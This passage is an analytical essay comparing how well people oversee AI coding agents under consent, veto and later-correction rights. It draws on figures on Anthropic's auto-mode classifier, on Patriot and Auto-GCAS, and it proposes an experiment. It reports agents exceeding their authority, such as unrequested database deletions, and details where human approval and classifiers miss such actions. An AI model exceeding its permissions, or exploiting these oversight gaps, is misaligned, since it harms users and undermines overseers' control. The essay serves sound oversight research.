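| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Running the classifier and also asking the testers would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where a second opinion would have been most useful.

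Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Getting used to approving is the natural explanation for this drop, but some of it could come from comparing careful testers with hasty ones. Testers who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than those who read, which could skew the comparison unless the dangerous prompt appeared at a randomly chosen point for each tester.

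The larger problem is that the testers weren't working on their own projects, so a deleted database wouldn't have harmed them. By the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, people have no reason to spend time looking for errors that won't harm them. Under Lee and See's definition, hardly any trust was involved either. A programmer with her own customers' data at risk might catch far more than 13.6%. But she might also be busier than the testers, who knew that someone was evaluating them.

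Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since an agent that doesn't stop to ask can do more work. That interest alone seems unlikely to explain a gap between 14% and 89%, and an experiment by Yan, described by Salerno and colleagues, lends the result some support. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority.

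The classifier's 89% is compatible with an earlier result. In March, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted, though such a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. False alarms matter too, because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. In March, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic said then that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

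The study compared a person's consent with a machine's. No group of testers held a veto right, so it can't show how well people supervise an agent that runs until they stop it. The earlier formula for correction after the fact gives an idea of what such a group would have to achieve. If a user looks at a share *s* of the agent's actions, notices a dangerous one with chance *d* and can still undo it with chance *u*, she does better than the testers when

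*s* × *d* × *u* > 0.136.

A user who checks 20% of the actions, notices 80% of the dangerous ones among them and can undo 90% of those she notices just passes the threshold, at 0.144 (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9). If she can undo only 20%, as may happen with the most dangerous commands, she has to check 85% of the actions to pass.

### Comparing harm between modes

Anthropic analyzed sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, on accounts whose owners had agreed to this. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Severe harm that nobody had explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

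These figures are hard to interpret because users chose the mode themselves. A programmer who follows Anthropic's advice will approve actions by hand when she works on a live database and use auto mode for a hobby project. Serious harm would then be more common under manual approval even if both modes were equally good at preventing it. At companies that adopted auto mode, its users also completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), but the keenest users may have switched first.

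Counting only flagged sessions adds another problem. The invented figures below have the same number of serious harms in each mode:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 | 63 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Auto mode looks much safer here only because more of its harmless sessions were flagged. This could happen if auto mode sessions are longer and so contain more actions that look suspicious, or if actions that the classifier blocks still raise flags. Longer sessions could also bias the comparison against auto mode, because they offer more chances to do harm. Anthropic found the gap at every level of severity, but that doesn't rule out either bias, because both could affect every level.

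The change of default could provide a fairer comparison. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for Pro, Max and Team users who had never picked a mode, while Enterprise customers kept manual approval for the time being unless they opted in. Anthropic could compare the change in serious harm per 1,000 sessions between the two groups over the following weeks. It would need to count everyone whose default changed, including those who switched back.

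### What people's settings reveal about trust

By June 2026, many users had given up much of their right to approve agents' actions. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without their approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks and uses no classifier. Trębacz and colleagues found a similar habit at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits nearly everything because Python can run almost any program.

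These settings show reliance, but people can choose them for reasons other than trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them. Some of these users had accepted the risk because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Prompts are also of little use to people who can't judge the requests, and in 31 reports the prompt gave too little information, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do.

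Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents is unlikely to make anyone careless, so some unmeasured difference, such as the kind of work they do, probably explains the gap. If approval followed trust closely, the developers who knew of problems should have approved less freely, so approvals are a poor guide to how safe a developer thinks an agent is.

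Auto mode makes it harder still to infer trust in the agent from a user's decision to leave it running, because she also relies on a classifier. She may doubt the agent but trust the classifier to stop it. Limits on the agent can have the same effect. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Each of these properties would let a developer hand over more work without first trusting the agent more.

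Users once had to turn off approval prompts themselves, but auto mode has been the default since August, so a session in auto mode may also reflect no choice at all. Users who go against the default are more informative, such as someone who returns to manual approval after the agent breaks a file, though they may only be reacting to a riskier task. To see whether trust changes along with the setting, researchers could ask a random sample of users how often they expect the agent's next action to be right, just before they change modes and again a week later.

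## Whether the military findings transfer to AI agents

Usage data on coding agents can't show how a consent right compares with a veto right, because users choose their own settings. The military experiments assigned the rights, so it is tempting to apply their results to AI agents. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The military experiments show what happens when only the operator's decision rights change.
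2. Those effects arise because operators have limited attention and the machine rarely errs.
3. People who supervise AI agents also have limited attention, and their agents also rarely err.
4. The remaining differences between drones and AI agents don't reverse the effects.

If all four are true, programmers with a veto right over a coding agent should have a lighter workload and miss more errors than those with a consent right, but report about the same trust.

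The drone experiment changed more than decision rights. Moving from consent to veto also removed a prompt and put each label in a list of solved events. Some of this comes with the right itself, since an agent can't wait for approval without asking for it. The results might therefore carry over to a coding agent that interrupts people in a similar way, even if nobody can say whether the authority or the interruption caused them. But a designer could change the list or the wording of the messages without changing anyone's rights, so only the combined effect of a right and its usual interface might transfer.

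Limited attention plausibly explains why people miss errors they would recognise if they looked, but not why they miss errors that look correct. Many of Zhang and colleagues' participants overlooked leaks of their own secrets even in a short chat. The drones' labels were easier to check because the operator could compare each one with a photograph. Participants corrected the fewest labels under veto, when nothing prompted them to look.

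AI agents' worst errors may be much rarer than the drones' errors. A drone operator could see two wrong labels in five minutes. In OpenAI's illustration, an automated reviewer refused seven of 10,000 actions, or about one every 14 hours if an agent takes 100 actions an hour. A refused action isn't always an error, though, and ordinary bugs are more common. A drone operator also had only seconds for each label, whereas a programmer can leave an edit until the next day. Her time is still limited, so she will leave many edits unchecked, but she can choose which ones to check and when, which makes later correction more useful to her than it was to the drone operator.

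Testing the laboratory findings on military systems in service would make it easier to judge whether the remaining differences reverse the effects. If the findings don't hold for those systems, there is little reason to expect them to hold for coding agents.

### A system that takes the controls from fighter pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, stops F-16 fighters from hitting the ground when the pilot is disoriented or unconscious. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, reports that it acts when 1.5 seconds remain to avoid a crash. It rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then hands back control. Pilots can override it or turn it off. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page from about 2019, credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since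 late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The US Air Force was still expanding the system in 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

To decide when the Air Force's collision avoidance system should step in, engineers had test pilots fly towards terrain, pull up at their own comfort threshold, and rate their anxiety. The system had to wait until a recovery would no longer annoy the pilots. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that the designers ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way.

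Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms was the main reason for their trust in the system. The pilots also valued its reliability, its familiar manoeuvre and two arrows on the display that meet as the moment of takeover approaches. This fits the explanation that trust follows the performance people see. By the same standard, most permission prompts are false alarms. OpenAI's reviewer approved nearly all the requests it received, so interrupting a person to answer them would rarely have been justified. Pilots would probably turn off such a system, as many users of coding agents have turned off their prompts.

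The interviews can't show how the system's authority affected trust, because no version asked the pilot before acting, and such a version would be useless to an unconscious pilot. Comparing it with earlier systems, which only gave warnings, wouldn't isolate the effect of authority either, because those systems were also prone to false alarms. Lyons says in Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust* that pilots initially disliked a system that takes full control of the aircraft, so their later acceptance more likely came from its performance than from a liking for high autonomy. The test pilots may also have been unusually favourable, since they had worked on the system and Koltai and colleagues found that most of them strongly trusted its engineers.

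Experience seems to have made pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS more robust than one pilot predicted. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) cites this pilot's view that a single mistake would probably make pilots switch the system off. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of the study reported in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, and found that they generally trusted the system appropriately. The pilots remained somewhat sceptical and attributed faults to hardware problems, and the lives the system had saved supported their trust. There had been about a dozen saves in a fleet of more than 600 aircraft, so most pilots must have heard about them from others. Participants in the drone experiment had to rely on the researchers' word because the system they used had no such reputation.

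Pilots also do the flying themselves and Auto-GCAS only occasionally takes over, whereas programmers leave the work to a coding agent and step in when needed. The classifier that checks commands in Claude Code's auto mode is a closer counterpart to Auto-GCAS. The pilots' experience suggests that users will accept such a check if it rarely blocks good actions, but it is little evidence of how well they will supervise the agent. Lyons and colleagues warn that the arrows could encourage pilots to fly more dangerously, and users who count on a classifier might likewise give the agent riskier jobs.

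### Patriot and its friendly-fire incidents

Patriot crews supervise a machine that does most of the work. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with the system as an engineering psychologist. Operators must approve each shot in Patriot's semi-automatic mode and can veto shots in its automatic mode. In both modes, the crew can still abort the missile in flight.

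Cummings and colleagues present the two friendly-fire incidents of 2003 as failures of a veto right, but the official account of the first is different. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the radar display showed an anti-radar missile heading straight for the battery. It was a British Tornado returning to base. The battery's crew checked for a friendly identification signal and got none, because the aircraft's equipment had a fault. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched.

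Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, and course slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) say this was believed to be true during the shoot-downs, even though the incident sounds like a case of consent. It is therefore poor evidence that a veto right is more dangerous than a consent right. Inattention was not clearly the problem either, since the crew looked at the track and tested it. They lacked information, partly because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Waiting would probably have helped, because the system would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

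After this incident, commanders wanted a chance to review targets before the system fired. Hawley describes how they kept Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. In effect, they had improvised a consent right. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18.

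The officer had given consent without intending to. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile after launch, which Hawley considers unfair hindsight. A consent right is of little use to people who don't know what their approval will set off, such as a programmer who approves a script from its name without seeing what it does. After the incident, the Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time for that, so Hawley thinks the requirement took Patriot out of combat.

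Nobody measured the crews' trust with a questionnaire, but the Army had taught them to trust the system. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, cites a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but operator training never covered this. The crews' trust came from their instructors and from Patriot's reputation after the 1991 Gulf War, and they had little chance to correct it. The Army had also cut training and put less experienced people in the crews. Later crews learned to question the system's classifications, but DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, still judged operator training inadequate in 2013.

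Patriot also shows that a single reliability figure can mislead. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign. Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, about one per 20,000 flights. But US units made only 11 engagements, so 18% of them were against friendly aircraft. An operator who judges the system by all the flights will trust it far more than one who judges it only by the times it is about to fire. Similarly, a coding agent could be right in 99.9% of its actions but wrong in a fifth of its database deletions.

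Patriot's automatic mode is an example of a failed transfer. Hawley traces its logic to Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where nearly everything on the radar would have been hostile. Patriot used the same logic in airspace full of friendly aircraft. A default that is sensible in one setting can be dangerous in another with far more friendly targets, even if the operators have the same rights in both.

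Laboratory research gave some warning of the Patriot incidents. A 1992 paper by Hawley applied existing studies of automation to air defence. After the incidents, a technical specialist on the investigating team told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. This is Hawley's account, and a general list of automation's dangers would fit many accidents. Still, it suggests that people monitor poorly during long uneventful periods in real operations, as they do in the laboratory. An Army general described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". But neither Patriot nor Auto-GCAS allows a comparison of trust or error-catching under consent and veto, so the experiments' main findings remain untested even in the field they came from.

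### How supervising a coding agent differs from the drone missions

| Condition | Drone experiment | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Fixed at 92%; announced as about 90% | Varies with the task and the model; users have to work it out |
| Possible decisions | Three labels | Almost any command |
| Errors | Visible in a photograph | May pass every test |
| Time at one level | Five minutes | Weeks or months |
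| Choice of level | Assigned | A default that users can usually change |
| Undoing an error | Possible until the convoy leaves | Easy for most edits, impossible for some actions |
| Training | About ten minutes, then a practice mission | No standard training |
| Explaining and asking | No explanations; fixed rules for asking | Can explain its choices and decide when to ask |

**Reliability.** Participants in the drone experiment could rely on the announced reliability figure, but a programmer has to judge her agent by the mistakes she notices. How many she notices may depend on what rights the agent's level of autonomy leaves her. The level of autonomy could therefore affect stated trust more with coding agents than it did with drones.

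An operator can check a label at a glance, but checking a 300-line edit can take a programmer longer than a drone mission. This makes careful approval slower and habitual approval more tempting. If the edit is wrong, the programmer also can't fix it by picking another answer from a menu.

Some errors are hard to spot until the agent has acted, such as code that runs slowly on real data. For these errors, the finding that people catch fewer errors under veto than under consent could reverse. Suppose a programmer would recognise 10% of them in permission prompts. If she instead inspected half of the agent's finished work and recognised 60% of the errors there, she would catch 30% overall. Consent would keep its advantage for errors that are obvious beforehand, such as a command to delete the wrong folder.

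Five minutes is too short for habits to form. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports a four-week trial with 29 drivers. In the last two weeks, they were more likely to be distracted or take both hands off the wheel with partial automation than when driving manually, though the pattern differed between the three groups. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) used over 200 hours of flight tests from 2021 to 2023 to examine how trust forms and declines. Over months, programmers may stop looking at finished work, but they may also stop reading prompts, as the falling catch rate of Anthropic's testers suggests. It is unclear which right loses more of its value over time.

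*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* cites earlier work in which operators trusted a system more when they had authority over how it functioned. A programmer who can switch back to permission prompts at any time keeps some of this authority while her agent acts alone, and so does a pilot who can turn off Auto-GCAS. Participants in the drone experiment couldn't change the level of autonomy, so the results may understate how much people trust an agent they have chosen to let act by default.

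The drone results are most relevant to work that people can undo for a while, such as edits to a file. They are a poor guide to sending emails or deleting data without a backup. The Patriot incidents are a closer comparison for those actions, since an operator could abort a missile only while it was in flight.

**Training.** Most participants in the drone experiment were new to drones, whereas many programmers can judge code without an agent's help. Such expertise may lower trust. In *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation*, Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 drone operators and found that those with at least 100 hours of flying crewed aircraft rated drones as less trustworthy, although they were no less inclined to trust automation in general. But a person can know the work well without knowing where the machine fails. Hawley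 wants crews to practise on difficult cases instead of rote drills, and a programmer who has only seen her agent succeed hasn't had that kind of practice.

An agent that decides when to ask doesn't fit any single level of the drone experiment. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* describes a similar trade-off. A cockpit system that abruptly takes control may surprise the pilot and damage the pilot's later reliance on it, but one that always needs a lengthy confirmation is of little use in an emergency. The paper proposes agreeing on rules for each situation in advance. If an AI agent normally asks before risky actions, a user may also take its silence as a sign that an action is safe, and check less carefully just when the agent has failed to recognise a risk.

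Longer use probably makes supervision worse whether operators have the right to consent to actions beforehand or to correct them afterwards, but hidden errors and reversible edits favour later correction. The assumption that none of the differences between military systems and AI agents reverses the effects found in the military studies is therefore most doubtful for error-catching and more plausible for workload.

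### Four findings, compared with evidence on AI agents

The drone experiment found little effect of autonomy level on stated trust, and two experiments on AI agents are consistent with that result. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor He and colleagues found a significant difference in trust between people who could approve every action and people who had no say. But all three experiments could have missed moderate differences, and neither of the two on AI agents included a veto right.

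The claim that **consent is the best compromise** has the least support. Even the drone experiment found no significant advantage of consent over veto. In He and colleagues' experiment, letting people approve actions without a say over the plan didn't raise the share of correct results, and Anthropic's testers let through most of the dangerous commands even though they had the right to refuse consent. These results count against consent as a strong safeguard, but they don't show that veto is better. Consent may still be the better of two weak safeguards when an action can't be undone.

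**Lower workload.** The evidence partly agrees. Participants in the study by He and colleagues reported more effort when they had to check the agent's actions than when they had no rights over them, but the study didn't compare checking with a veto. The benefit may also not last outside the laboratory. The drone operator had four drones at every level of autonomy, but a programmer who no longer has to answer prompts can start a second agent. Her workload could then return to its old level, with more work done and less of it checked.

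The military studies found that people catch fewer errors when they can veto a system's actions than when they must approve each one. Neither the agent experiments nor the usage data compare these two arrangements. The closest evidence is from Zhang and colleagues, whose participants recognised leaks about as often when they could only watch as when they approved every message. However, both groups had the same short chat in front of them, whereas the main danger of a veto is that people stop looking. Anthropic's figures show how often users interrupt an agent, but not how many of its errors they miss.

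### An experiment with real work

A company could make the missing comparison by having its programmers use the same version of one coding agent for six weeks. For the first four weeks, each programmer would get one of three rights, chosen at random, over actions such as running commands, deleting files and sending messages:

| Group | When the agent acts | What the programmer can do |
|---|---|---|
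| Consent | After she approves | Approve or refuse |
| Timed veto | After 30 seconds | Block the action before the time runs out |
| Later correction | Immediately | Undo the action, if possible, until the end of the next day |

Every group would see the same description of each action in the same place on the screen. Only the timing and the buttons would differ, which would avoid the changes in wording and layout that complicated the drone experiment.

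Agents make different errors on different projects, so the researchers would plant the same 20 errors for every programmer, about one per working day and in random order. Half would be reversible, such as an edit that breaks a rarely used function, and half irreversible, such as a message to the wrong customer. Software would block each planted action to prevent harm, but show it as completed if the programmer let it through. Participants would know that tests might occur, but not when. This might make them more careful than usual, though every group would get the same warning. Reviewers who didn't know which group a programmer was in could also check a random sample of the agent's other actions to measure natural errors.

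The researchers should record whether the programmer notices each error and, separately, whether she notices it in time to prevent the damage. Someone in the later-correction group may spot every misdirected message but be unable to unsend any of them. Along with workload ratings, the researchers should record how many agents each person runs at once, in case people use the time they save to take on more work.

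Each Friday, participants would estimate how many of the agent's next 100 actions will be correct, so that researchers can compare their expectations with the agent's actual accuracy. In the fourth week, half of each group would see a list of all the planted errors just before answering. If trust is higher under later correction only among people who haven't seen the list, that is probably because they noticed fewer mistakes. In the last two weeks, all participants could choose which right to have, which would show whether they keep the one they were given and whether choosing it changes their trust.

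To support the claim that autonomy has little effect on trust, the experiment has to be large enough to rule out a gap that matters. If answers to the Friday question have a standard deviation of 15 points and two rights produce equal trust, about 155 people per group would give an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of more than 5 points between them. If the share of errors each person catches also has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, groups of that size could reliably detect a difference of about 6 percentage points in that share, even after a correction for comparing three groups.

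The researchers should commit in advance to reporting each week separately. Suppose the consent group catches 40% of planted errors in the first week, then 30%, 20% and 10%, while the later-correction group catches 20% every week. The four-week averages, 25% and 20%, would favour consent, even though programmers in the later-correction group would be catching twice as many errors by the fourth week.
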